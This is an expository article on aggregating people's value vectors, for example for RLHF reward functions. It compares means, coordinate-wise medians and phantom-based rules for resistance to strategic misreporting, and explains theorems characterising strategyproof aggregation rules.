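# Combining many people's value vectors: which multidimensional medians resist manipulation

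## Value vectors, medians and what counts as manipulation

Preference aggregation is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective choice. Most of it concerns voting, where people rank or name candidates. In another form, each person submits a *value vector*, a list with one number for each feature or principle that bears on the decision. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns everyone's reported vectors into one vector that applies to all of them. Averaging is the rule most people think of first, but it gives more influence to anyone who exaggerates, and the usual remedy is to use a median instead.

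Three research fields are relevant to choosing a median. Social choice theorists study when people gain by misreporting their preferences. Researchers in robust statistics study how many bad data points it takes to make an estimate worthless. Economists and computer scientists who work on facility location study where to build something like a library when every resident wants it nearby and some may lie about where they live. A value vector is also a location, in a space with one axis per principle.

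### Where a value vector comes from

Few people could say what weight they give to each principle, so researchers usually infer the weights from choices. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) did this with survey data on kidney allocation in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Each respondent made about 400 choices between two patients. The survey described every patient by five features: elderly dependants, life years gained, obesity, weekly working hours and years spent waiting.

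Write φ(a) for the list of patient a's features and θ for one respondent's weights. The patient's score is θ·φ(a), which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b)

Suppose a respondent gives a weight of 0.2 to each life year gained, 0.3 to each year of waiting and no weight to anything else. Patient a would gain ten more years of life than patient b, but b has waited four years longer. Patient a's score is therefore higher by 0.2 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.8, so the model predicts that this respondent picks a about 69% of the time. Fitting finds the θ that makes the respondent's actual choices most probable.

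Vectors fitted to the kidney data predicted 87.8% of the choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues had held back for testing. Some of the remaining error comes from the respondents, who contradicted themselves on 6.9% of repeated comparisons. The same method predicted only 60.1% of choices in the Moral Machine, an online study that asked millions of people whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Each vector there has 20 numbers, and the average respondent in the test had supplied only 69 choices from which to estimate them. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues had faced the same shortage of data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), where they had roughly 14 Moral Machine comparisons per person. In a food-donation project, where many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons, the fitted models predicted about 90% of choices. A value vector is therefore an estimate,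 and sometimes a rough one, even when nobody tries to distort it.

A survey designer doesn't have to pick the features either. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in a set of moral dilemmas and condense them into ten named scales, one of which runs from "Public" to "Private". In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learned shared features from people's rankings of language model responses, then fit only the weights for each new person. Both methods give each person their own θ, the kind of vector that can serve as a reward function in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of responses.

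### What a person wants from the outcome

Whether a person gains by lying depends on which outcomes they prefer. The usual assumption is that each person has an *ideal point*, the combined vector they most want chosen, and prefers outcomes closer to it. For value vectors, the ideal point is normally the person's own true vector. Closeness means Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each coordinate.

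There are reasons to doubt this modelling choice. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, point out that the space often has no natural geometry unless the problem is about real places, so adding up the differences on each issue may describe a voter's preferences better. Some people also care far more about one coordinate than another.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) raises a different objection to using distance. If a system uses the combined vector only to rank options, then only the vector's direction matters, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) produce identical rankings. The paper shows that, under a symmetry assumption about the options, two vectors agree on a share 1 − angle/π of all pairs of options. Vectors at right angles therefore agree on half the pairs, whatever their lengths. Distance has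 the advantage of giving every lie a measurable gain, which is how much closer it brings the outcome to the liar's true vector, but the objection matters for systems that only rank options.

### Four people and an average

In an invented example, a group of four must choose two numbers, such as the weights to put on privacy and candour, with 0 as neutral for both.

| Person | Ideal point |
|---|---|
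| Ana | (−1, 2) |
| Ben | (−2, 0) |
| Chi | (2, 0) |
| Dee | (1, −1) |

If everyone is honest, the mean is (0, 0.25), about 2.02 from Ana's ideal point. If Ana reports (−5, 9) instead, the four reports add up to (−4, 8), and the mean is her ideal point, (−1, 2). To calculate this false report, she needs only the sum of the other three reports, (1, −1), which she subtracts from four times her ideal point.

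The trick works for any target and any number of people, though the lie must be larger in a larger group. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) calls such a rule arbitrarily manipulable by a single voter. Capping the reports limits the damage but doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If every number had to be between −3 and 3, Ana could still report (−3, 3) and pull the mean to (−0.5, 0.5), which cuts her distance from 2.02 to 1.58.

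Noothigattu and colleagues proposed averaging people's fitted vectors to decide what a driverless car should do. Feffer and colleagues analysed that proposal for a majority and a minority, assuming that members of each group agree with one another. They fixed the length of every reported vector, so the groups could misreport only its direction. When both groups misreport to their own advantage, the process sometimes never settles. Whenever it does settle, the majority gets its way in every disputed case, however large the minority.

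### Why the median of a line cannot be gamed

On the first number, the ideal points in order are Ben −2, Ana −1, Dee 1 and Chi 2. The median is the middle report when the number of people is odd. When it is even, there are two middle reports, and from here on the median is always the lower one, so the outcome here is −1.

Dee, at 1, would like a higher outcome. If she reports 5, or 500, the two lowest reports are still −2 and −1, so the outcome stays at −1. She can move it only by reporting a value below −1. A report of −1.5 makes the outcome −1.5, and anything under −2 makes it −2, both worse for her than the −1 she gets by reporting truthfully. Dee's *menu*, the set of outcomes she can bring about by varying her report while the others' stay fixed, runs from −2 to −1, and her honest report produces the point on it closest to her own position.

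The same holds for everybody. The other people's reports set a lower and an upper limit. The outcome is a person's own report if it falls between those limits, and the nearer limit otherwise. A person whose ideal point lies within the limits gets it by telling the truth. A person whose ideal point lies outside them gets the best available outcome by telling the truth, and can only move the median further away by misreporting. The argument works without a measure of distance, as long as people like the outcome less the further it moves from their ideal in either direction, which social choice theorists call single-peaked preferences.

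With an even number of reports, whether the median resists manipulation depends on the convention used to define it. Many textbooks and software packages take the midpoint of the two middle values, which here are −1 and 1, so the outcome is 0. Under that rule, Dee gains by reporting 3. The middle values become −1 and 2, the midpoint rises to 0.5, and her distance from the outcome halves. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the same failure with two voters. Taking the lower middle value avoids it, and so does adding a fixed extra report, called a phantom, to make the total odd.

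Elkind and colleagues observe that other rules on a line are as safe from lies as the median, such as always choosing the leftmost report or the report at any other fixed rank. Resistance to lying alone therefore does not single out the median, which is one reason we need other measures.

### Measuring lies, sabotage and cost

A rule is *strategyproof* if no one can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. On a line, the lower-middle median is strategyproof but the mean is not. Even one profitable lie in one contrived profile makes a rule fail, so researchers have developed ways to grade the rules that fail.

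El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule *α-strategyproof* if telling the truth leaves a person at most 1 + α times as far from their ideal point as their best lie would. Under the midpoint rule, Dee ends up at distance 1 if she tells the truth and 0.5 if she tells her best lie. The ratio is 2, so α must be at least 1. The mean is not α-strategyproof for any α, because Ana's lie reduces her distance to zero.

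In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) measure how much a person can gain by misreporting. They call a rule *ε-strategyproof* if misreporting can raise a person's expected utility by at most ε. If Dee's utility is minus her distance from the outcome, she can gain 0.5 by misreporting under the midpoint rule, so ε must be at least 0.5 for that rule. The definition uses expected utility because people in this setting submit noisy comparisons, and a person misreports by answering as though they had a different θ.

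The same lie can be very serious on α and negligible on ε. Someone who lies to cut their distance from 0.02 to 0.001 gains by a factor of 20, which α measures, but only by an amount of 0.019, which ε measures. A guarantee on one scale should therefore not be treated as a guarantee on the other.

People may also collude. A rule is *group-strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport together so that every member gains. On the line, Chi and Dee both want a higher number, but if both report 100, the outcome is still −1. To raise it, they would need Ana or Ben to report a higher number too, and whichever of them did so would be worse off. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that, in one dimension with single-peaked preferences, every strategyproof rule is also group-strategyproof.

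Resistance to sabotage has its own measure, the *breakdown point*, which is the smallest fraction of reports that, chosen maliciously, can move the outcome arbitrarily far. Liu, Zuo and Wang (2016), in *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, count malicious reports as additions to n honest ones. One added report can move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/(n + 1), whereas the median on a line has a breakdown point of 1/2. With our four honest people, one fake participant is enough to break the mean, but breaking the median takes four.

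*Social cost* is the sum of the distances from everyone's ideal point to the outcome. On the line, the outcome −1 is at distance 1 from Ben, 0 from Ana, 2 from Dee and 3 from Chi, so its social cost is 6. The *approximation ratio* is the worst case, over all profiles, of a rule's social cost divided by the lowest possible social cost. For the median on a line it is 1, the lowest possible ratio. Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* that moving away from the median takes the outcome further from at least half the people, and what the rest gain cannot outweigh that. The leftmost-report rule does much worse. With one person at 0 and three at 1, it chooses 0, which has a social cost of 3, when choosing 1 would have a social cost of 1. Its ratio is 3 for four people and n − 1 for n people.

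### Why a rule can pass one test and fail another

The midpoint rule shows how different these properties are, because it withstands 49% malicious reports but still rewards a small lie. If 49 of 100 participants report anything they like, both middle values still lie within the range of the 51 honest reports, so the outcome does too. Yet someone in Dee's position, just above the midpoint, can gain by exaggerating modestly.

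The leftmost-report rule has the opposite fault. It is strategyproof, but a single participant can move the outcome to minus a million by reporting that number. Strategyproofness guarantees only that people who have an ideal point, and want the outcome close to it, can't gain by misreporting it. A person who wants an outcome near −2 therefore has no reason to report minus a million, but a vandal or a bot might do so anyway.

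Breakdown analysis and incentive analysis also make different assumptions about the participants. Breakdown analysis usually assumes an honest majority and asks how far the rest can move the result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that for decisions such as content moderation, it is more realistic to expect every participant to push for their own target, so there may be no honest majority. They study the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the reports. In more than one dimension, no minority can move this point arbitrarily far, but a single voter can still gain by misreporting.

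### One median on a line, several in a plane

The lower-middle median on a line is strategyproof and group-strategyproof, has the highest breakdown point one could reasonably ask for, and minimises social cost. But value vectors almost always have two or more numbers, and then it is no longer clear what "the median" refers to.

*On the breakdown point of transport-based quantiles* (2024) notes that the median on a line relies on the natural ordering of numbers, and that there are several natural ways to generalise it to two or more dimensions. Points in a plane have no natural order from lowest to highest, so there is no middle one. Statisticians have instead taken some property of the ordinary median and looked for the point that has it in higher dimensions. *Computing the Oja Median in R* (2016) compares four of the resulting medians, which differ in how much contamination they tolerate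 and in whether the answer depends on the choice of axes.

Properties that a single median has on a line can belong to different points in the plane. Taking the lower middle value on each coordinate separately gives Ana, Ben, Chi and Dee the outcome (−1, 0). The point with the lowest social cost is (1/3, 0), where the straight lines from Ana to Dee and from Ben to Chi cross. Either point could reasonably be called the group's median, and Ben and Dee would disagree about which to use.

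## Taking the median one coordinate at a time

The simplest way to extend the median to value vectors is to apply it to each coordinate separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of everyone's first numbers, then of their second numbers, and so on. For Ana, Ben, Chi and Dee, the lower median of the first numbers is −1, as before. The second numbers are −1, 0, 0 and 2, with a lower median of 0, so the outcome is (−1, 0).

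None of the four asked for (−1, 0). The −1 comes from Ana and the 0 from Ben and Chi. Even though the rule combines coordinates from different people's reports, no one can benefit from a lie that gives ground on one coordinate to gain more on another. This follows from the shape of each person's menu.

### Why no lie helps

On each coordinate, the other people's reports set a lower and an upper limit, just as they do for the median on a line. Suppose the rule selects the kth smallest of n reports, and write the others' numbers in ascending order as z(1), z(2), …, z(n − 1). The limits are then z(k − 1) and z(k), so a person who reports t gets:

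outcome = min( z(k), max( z(k − 1), t ) )

In other words, the rule *clamps* t to the interval between two neighbouring reports.

The lower median of four has k = 2. The others' first numbers are −2, 1 and 2, so the rule clamps Ana's first number to [−2, 1]. Their second numbers are −1, 0 and 0, so it clamps her second number to [−1, 0]. Ana can choose her two numbers independently, so her menu is the rectangle [−2, 1] × [−1, 0]. With more coordinates, the menu is a box.

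Ana's ideal point is (−1, 2), and telling the truth gets her (−1, 0), at distance 2. Every point on her menu has a second number of 0 or less, so none is closer to her than 2. The others are in the same position:

| Person | Ideal point | First number can be | Second number can be | Distance to (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (−1, 2) | −2 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 2 |
| Ben | (−2, 0) | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 1 |
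| Chi | (2, 0) | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 | 3 |
| Dee | (1, −1) | −2 to −1 | 0 only | 2.24 |

In each row, (−1, 0) is the closest point on the menu to that person's ideal point. For any profile, the outcome is the menu point closest to each person's ideal, because squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. Clamping makes each term as small as the menu allows, and on a box, reducing one term never increases another. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) describes the response to one person's report as the projection of that report onto a box, meaning the nearest point of the box.

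The argument also holds for people who care more about some coordinates than others. If Ana minds a gap in privacy ten times as much as an equal gap in candour, the privacy term in her sum gets a larger multiplier, but the same clamped value minimises the sum. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how strongly anyone feels about each coordinate. The proof requires separable preferences, meaning that a person's best value on one coordinate doesn't depend on the others, and it covers only one person lying at a time.

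### Phantoms, defaults and supermajorities

In the four-person example, choosing the lower of the two middle values has the same effect as adding a phantom fifth report that is lower than every real one on both coordinates and taking the ordinary median of all five. This convention tilts the outcome towards low numbers. A designer who prefers to tilt it towards neutrality can place the phantom at (0, 0) instead. The first numbers are then −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the second numbers are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 2, and the outcome moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 0).

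The proof still holds with phantoms, because each phantom is another report that stays fixed while a person varies their own. The rule therefore still clamps that person's number to an interval between two neighbouring reports.

Moulin's 1980 construction adds n − 1 phantoms to n real reports and takes the median of all 2n − 1 numbers. Placing n − k phantoms below every possible report and k − 1 above produces the kth smallest real report, so the rules that pick the leftmost report, or the report at any other fixed rank, are special cases. Phantoms at ordinary values instead build a default into the rule.

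Suppose nine people are setting one weight that is currently 0, and they report −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The designer places some of the eight phantoms at 0 and splits the rest evenly between the two extremes, so they cancel out.

| Phantoms at 0 | People who must want an increase before the weight rises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 of 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 of 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 of 9 | 1 |
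| 8 | 9 of 9 | 0 |

With four phantoms at 0, the rule takes the seventh smallest of 13 numbers. They begin −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, so the outcome is 2, the highest value that at least seven people reported or exceeded. In general, with q phantoms at the default and the rest split evenly, the outcome moves off the default only if at least (n + q + 1)/2 people are on the same side of it. With all eight phantoms at the default, one person can block any change, as the person who reported −1 does here.

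The requirement can also differ by direction. If the designer puts four phantoms at the bottom, two at 0 and two at the top, seven people must agree to raise the weight above 0, but only five to lower it below 0. That would suit a weight that the designer wants to be easier to lower than to raise.

Phantoms can make a median behave somewhat like an average. Elkind and colleagues describe the uniform phantom mechanism, which works on a scale from 0 to 1 and spaces the phantoms evenly at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. With four people, the phantoms are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If one person reports 1 and the other three report 0, the outcome is 0.25, which is also the mean. If two report 1 and two report 0, the outcome and the mean are both 0.5. The two can differ when people report values in between. For example, if the reports are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, the mean is 0.4 but the outcome is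 0.25. Nobody can gain by exaggerating under this mechanism, whereas people can under a true average.

A designer who isn't sure where to put the phantoms can use an interpretation that Elkind and colleagues credit to the economist William Thomson. For each i from 1 to n − 1, the designer decides what the outcome should be if i people demand the top of the scale and everyone else demands the bottom. That outcome is the position of the ith lowest phantom. Strategyproofness then determines the outcome for every other set of reports.

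### Unequal coalitions and limited outcomes

The box argument allows a different rule on each coordinate. One weight can follow the plain median while another has a default that only a supermajority can change. People's reports can also count unequally, and the most general family of these rules describes influence in terms of coalitions.

Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, define what economists call a *generalized median voter scheme* for coordinates that take whole-number values. For each value v on a coordinate, the designer lists the coalitions strong enough to hold the outcome at v or below. Adding members never weakens a coalition, a coalition listed at v is also listed at every higher value, and every coalition is listed at the highest value. The outcome is the lowest v for which the people who reported v or less form a listed coalition. If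 every list consists of the strict majorities, the scheme is the plain median for an odd number of people. If only a coalition's size matters, but the required size varies with v, the scheme is a median with phantoms.

Barberà's *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives* gives an example with three people and two coordinates. The first coordinate runs from 1 to 3 and is set to the median report. The second runs from 1 to 4 and is set to the lower of the reports from persons 1 and 2. When the three report (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 4), the outcome is (2, 1). Persons 2 and 3 both wanted a 4 on the second coordinate, but person 1 held it at 1. An organisation could use this kind of rule to give a safety reviewer a veto over one weight and an ordinary vote on the rest.

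Unequal influence doesn't give anyone a reason to lie. Someone whose ideal value lies above the outcome isn't in the coalition that holds it down, so that coalition succeeds whatever they report. Reporting a lower value could only help the people who want the outcome even lower. The reverse holds for someone whose ideal value lies below the outcome.

Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, studied rules that can select every point on a box-shaped grid of outcomes. They proved that, when people may hold any preference in a broad class, such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a generalized median voter scheme. In this class, each person has an ideal point and prefers b to c whenever b lies in the smallest box that has the ideal point and c at opposite corners. The class excludes anyone whose preferred weight on privacy shifts with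 the weight on candour.

The assumption that the possible outcomes form a box can fail in practice, because some designers require the weights in a value vector to sum to 1. If three people report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which violates that requirement. A nonzero median could be rescaled to sum to 1, but a person's menu would then no longer be a box and the proof would no longer apply. Barberà reports a 1997 result with Jordi Massó and Alejandro Neme about constrained outcomes. A generalized median voter scheme always stays within the permitted outcomes if and only if its winning coalitions on different coordinates overlap in a particular way, which they call the intersection property. Leaving the weights unconstrained is safer where the application allows it.

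### What else is strategyproof when preferences are separable

Theorems leave little room for a rule that avoids the oddities of medians and still gives people no reason to lie. If people may rank outcomes in any way, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a rule with more than two possible outcomes is either dictatorial, meaning that one person's favourite always wins, or open to manipulation. Under certain restrictions on preferences, medians resist manipulation, and a series of theorems shows that few other rules do.

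A rule is *anonymous* if the outcome depends on the reports but not on who submitted them, and *Pareto optimal* if no other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Moulin proved that when outcomes have a fixed order on a line and people may hold any single-peaked preferences over them, a rule is anonymous, Pareto optimal and strategyproof if and only if it is the median of the n reported ideal points and n − 1 phantoms. Without Pareto optimality, the theorem allows n + 1 phantoms. The two extra phantoms allow rules that ignore everybody's reports. For example, if all n + 1 phantoms are at 0.3, they outnumber the real reports and the outcome is always 0.3. Moulin assumed that the rule uses only people's ideal points. Elkind and colleagues note that later work removed this assumption for rules that can select every outcome.

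Border and Jordan extended the result to any number of dimensions in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, a 1981 working paper that appeared in a journal in 1983. They assumed that each person has an ideal point, likes outcomes less the further they lie from it along any straight line, and has separable preferences. They required only that the rule be strategyproof and *unanimous*, which means that it selects the ideal point when everybody has the same one. They proved that any such rule depends only on the ideal points and consists of a separate one-dimensional rule for each coordinate, each of which is also strategyproof and unanimous.

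Border and Jordan call those one-dimensional rules *uncompromising*. If a person's ideal value is higher than the outcome, moving it anywhere else above the outcome changes nothing, so exaggerating it has no effect. Because Border and Jordan didn't assume anonymity, a rule for N people can have up to 2^N phantoms, each tied to a particular coalition.

The theorem needs unanimity as well as strategyproofness. Border and Jordan give the example of a rule on a line that selects −1 if nobody's ideal value is above 0, and +1 otherwise. When people rank outcomes by distance, this rule is strategyproof, since anyone above 0 prefers +1 and can bring it about, while nobody at or below 0 prefers +1 to −1. But it isn't a median, and it jumps from one end to the other when a single report crosses 0. In *Strategy-proofness on Euclidean spaces*, Storcken, Peters and colleagues (1997) found that when preferences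 are weighted sums of squared differences, a strategyproof rule need not be continuous or split by coordinate, but adding either unanimity or Pareto optimality guarantees both properties.

Border and Jordan also found that a differentiable rule of this kind must be either constant or dictatorial. This is because of clamping, which makes the outcome follow a person's report inside an interval and stop abruptly at its ends. An engineer who replaces the median with a smooth approximation, perhaps because a training procedure needs gradients, therefore gives up exact strategyproofness.

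### When people care only about distance

Border and Jordan's proof needs a rule that is strategyproof for *every* separable preference, so it doesn't settle the case where people care only about straight-line distance. Preferences based on distance are only some of the separable ones. A rule for them has to prevent fewer kinds of manipulation, so more rules might be strategyproof.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a person's menu is a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and the rule always gives them the point of the disc nearest to their report. Someone with ideal point (2, 2) who cares only about distance would report it truthfully, because that gets them (0.71, 0.71), the best point available. Someone with the same ideal point who weights squared gaps on the first coordinate 100 times as heavily would do better by lying. The truth would leave them at a weighted squared distance of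 about 169 from their ideal, while reporting (2, 0) would get them (1, 0), at a distance of 104. This rules out a disc-shaped menu immediately if such people might take part. When everyone cares only about distance, no one person can gain by misreporting on the disc, so a proof has to rule it out by comparing what different people can bring about.

The second difficulty is that distance favours no particular axes. Jia points out that a person's ideal point determines their whole ranking through ordinary distance, which does not change when the axes are rotated. If a strategyproof rule does work coordinate by coordinate, the axes must therefore come from the rule itself.

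Researchers solved the problem in the plane first. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, bring together three theorems for an odd number n of people. Kim and Roush proved the first in 1984. Peters, van der Stel and Storcken proved the second in 1992 and the third in *Range convexity, continuity, and strategy-proofness of voting schemes* (1993). Each theorem shows that a rule that is anonymous, strategyproof and meets one further condition must be a coordinate-wise median with a certain number of phantoms along some pair of axes.

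| Further condition | Number of phantoms | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | n + 1 | Kim and Roush (1984) |
| Unanimity | n − 1 | Peters and colleagues (1993) |
| Pareto optimality | none | Peters and colleagues (1992) |

The converses also hold, so every rule of the kind described has the listed properties. A phantom here is a point in the plane whose coordinates may be infinite. The result for Pareto optimality is the most restrictive because it leaves only the choice of axes open.

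That last theorem depends on n being odd. With two people at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the lower median is (0, 0), which is 1 away from each of them, while the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is only 0.71 away. The plane theorem also extends beyond straight-line distance. According to *Strategy-proofness, Pareto optimality and strictly convex norms* (2001), anonymity, Pareto optimality and strategyproofness still leave only median schemes when people share any distance measure given by a strictly convex norm, meaning one whose "circles" have no straight edges.

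### A theorem for every dimension

Few value vectors have only two numbers. Jia's September 2026 paper extends the analysis to any number of dimensions d and any number of people n ≥ 3. Besides strategyproofness, the theorem assumes anonymity, unanimity, *translation equivariance* and *bounded individual influence*. Translation equivariance means that if everyone adds the same vector to their report, the outcome shifts by that vector. Bounded individual influence means that, once the other reports are fixed, no one can move the outcome arbitrarily far.

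A deterministic rule meets all five conditions if and only if it uses the same d perpendicular axes (an *orthonormal frame*) for every profile and, on each axis, selects the report whose rank is a number fixed for that axis, between 2 and n − 1. With three people, the only permitted rank is 2, so the rule must be the coordinate-wise median, with only the choice of axes left open.

Jia didn't have to assume continuity. A strategyproof rule is continuous exactly when the set of outcomes it can select is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Peters and colleagues had proved this in the plane, and Jia proved it in every dimension. A unanimous rule can select any point, so its set of outcomes is convex and, if it is strategyproof, it is also continuous. Border and Jordan's jumping rule can select only −1 or +1, which don't form a convex set.

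The coordinate-wise median isn't Pareto optimal in three dimensions, so Pareto optimality couldn't have been an assumption here. If three people report (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), the median is (0, 0, 0), at distance 2 from each. All three would prefer (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which is 1.63 away from each.

The theorem gives a quick test for any new proposal. The geometric median, for example, treats people alike, respects unanimity, shifts with the reports and, when there are at least three people, limits each person's influence. But it doesn't select fixed ranks along fixed axes, so it can't be strategyproof. Jia also uses the theorem to show that no anonymous strategyproof rule has a lower worst-case social cost than the coordinate-wise median.

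### How the proof uses menus

A person's menu is the set of outcomes they can bring about by changing their report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. If y is on the menu, a person whose ideal point is y must get y by reporting it, or they would have a reason to lie. So reporting any point on the menu produces that point, and an honest report always produces a menu point nearest to the person's ideal. If the rule is continuous, the menu is also convex, because otherwise the outcome would have to jump between two equally near points. A disc also meets these conditions, and most of Jia's proof goes into showing that the menus are boxes with the same axes.

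The first step reduces the group from n people to n − 2. Jia fixes the reports of all but two people and shows that there is exactly one absorbing point, meaning that if either of the two people reports it, it is the outcome whatever the other person reports. For example, suppose the rule takes the median of five reports on a line, and three of them are fixed at 0, 4 and 10. If one of the other two people reports 4, the median is 4 whatever the fifth report is, so the absorbing point is 4, the median of the three fixed reports. In general, mapping the n − 2 fixed reports to their absorbing point gives a rule for n − 2 people, and this smaller rule is also strategyproof.

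Jia then finds the shape of the smaller rule's menus. When two people report points a and b on such a menu and a third person varies their report, the outcomes the third person can reach behave like the interval between a and b. For any three points on the menu, the intervals between each pair meet in a single point, just as they do for three numbers on a line, where that point is the median. Mathematicians call such a structure a median algebra, and Jia discloses that ChatGPT suggested this approach. Since every outcome must also be the nearest point of an interval, Jia shows that the intervals line up with a set of perpendicular axes, and that within the menu the rule is the coordinate-wise median of three.

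This still allows the menu to have slanted edges. For example, the half-plane of points whose first number is no larger than their second has a slanted edge, but it contains the coordinate-wise median of any three of its points. To exclude such shapes, Jia considers reports from outside the menu. If an edge were slanted, one could choose a report inside the menu and two beyond that edge whose nearest points on the menu are different points, y and z. Working out the outcome in one order would give y, and in another order z. A rule can't select two outcomes for the same three reports, so every edge must be parallel to an axis and the menu is a box.

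At this stage, different boxes might still have different axes. Jia shows that if one menu of a rule extends to infinity in some direction, they all do. Such a direction gives an axis that every menu shares, and the rule splits into a one-dimensional rule along that axis and a rule with one fewer dimension. If there is no such direction, the menus are bounded and Jia can remove two more people. Repeating these steps leaves either a single dimension or one or two people, and these cases are easy to solve.

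The last step is to work back up to the original group. If the smaller rule selects rank k on an axis, the larger one selects rank k + 1 on that axis. In the five-person example, the median of three has rank 2 and the median of five has rank 3. Because of this shift, the final ranks can't be the lowest or the highest.

### Rules that escape the theorem

Each of Jia's assumptions excludes some strategyproof rule, and a designer may have good reason to want one of the excluded rules. Dropping bounded influence allows rules that choose the lowest or highest report on an axis, but these are seldom attractive, for the same reason that the leftmost-report rule is seldom attractive on a line.

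Dropping translation equivariance allows rules with a built-in default value. Jia's example is the median of five reports on a line and two phantoms at 0. If the reports are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the outcome is 2. If everybody lowers their report by 3, translation equivariance would require the outcome to fall to −1, but the phantoms keep it at 0. The rule is still anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof, and no single person can move the outcome arbitrarily far.

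Jia defends translation equivariance as natural when no location is special in advance. That is reasonable for choosing where to put a library in a town, but less so for value vectors, where a weight of 0 usually means that a principle doesn't count, and where people may be deciding whether to change an existing policy. So the theorem isn't an argument against phantoms for a designer who wants a default.

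A rule that isn't anonymous can give people unequal weight. In another of Jia's examples, there are four people, and the rule counts one of them twice before taking the coordinate-wise median of the five reports. If Chi is counted twice, the first numbers become −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, and the outcome moves from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). Chi's menu is now the smallest box that contains the other three reports, [−2, 1] × [−1, 2], and (1, 0) is the point in it nearest to Chi's ideal point, (2, 0). Everyone else's menu is also a box, so the rule remains strategyproof. An organisation could use such weights if one participant represents more people than another.

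These examples are still a kind of median. Border and Jordan showed that when preferences are separable, every unanimous strategyproof rule works one coordinate at a time. When people care only about distance, the question is still partly open. In the plane, a theorem by Peters and colleagues covers anonymous, unanimous rules with phantoms. In three or more dimensions, Jia leaves the classification of rules without translation equivariance or bounded influence to future work, so nobody yet knows whether an anonymous rule with a default could be strategyproof without being a coordinate-wise median with phantoms.

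## Choosing the axes, and values that depend on one another

Under Jia's theorem, a designer can choose the axes, and that choice changes the outcome. Suppose the group of four takes the medians of the sum and difference of each person's two numbers, instead of the medians of the numbers themselves. This rotates the axes by 45 degrees, apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect which report is in the middle.

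| Person | Ideal point | Sum of the two numbers | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 |
| Ben | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| Chi | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Dee | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

The lower median is 0 for the sums and −2 for the differences. The numbers with that sum and difference are −1 and 1, so the outcome is (−1, 1), whereas the original axes gave (−1, 0). Ana's distance from the outcome falls from 2 to 1, and everyone else ends up further away.

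Because the group has an even number of people, the direction of each axis matters too. If the designer subtracts the first number from the second instead, the lower median is the other middle report and the outcome is (1, −1), Dee's ideal point. In an odd group, reversing an axis has no effect, but turning the axes can still change the outcome. Without Chi, the other three get (−1, 0) on the original axes and (−1, 1) on the turned ones. Over all angles, the outcome's distance from Ana's ideal point ranges from 0.97 to 2.21.

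Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, trace this to a difference between the mean and the coordinate-wise median. Rotating everyone's reports and then taking the mean gives the same point as taking the mean and then rotating it, but with the coordinate-wise median, the order can change the result.

### Learned features have no natural axes

When each coordinate has a meaning, such as years spent waiting for a kidney, people can at least debate whether it is the right quantity to take a median of. The features that Barreto and colleagues learned from rankings of language model responses don't come with such meanings. Rotating θ and φ together leaves every score θ·φ unchanged, so the data can't show which rotation is correct. Two training runs could therefore predict every choice equally well and still produce different medians from the same people.

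Multiplying φ by any invertible matrix, and θ by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, also preserves every score. Unlike a rotation, this can stretch the space, which changes the distances between people as well as the axes.

Whoever picks the axes therefore has some power over the result, especially if they have already seen the reports. They can use this power without anyone misreporting, so strategyproofness doesn't prevent it. The simplest safeguard is to fix and publish the axes before collecting reports.

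If the reports determine the axes, for example through principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people differ most, then each person's report can turn the axes. Jia's theorem implies that such a rule can't be strategyproof for groups of three or more, because it meets all the other conditions but doesn't use the same axes for every profile.

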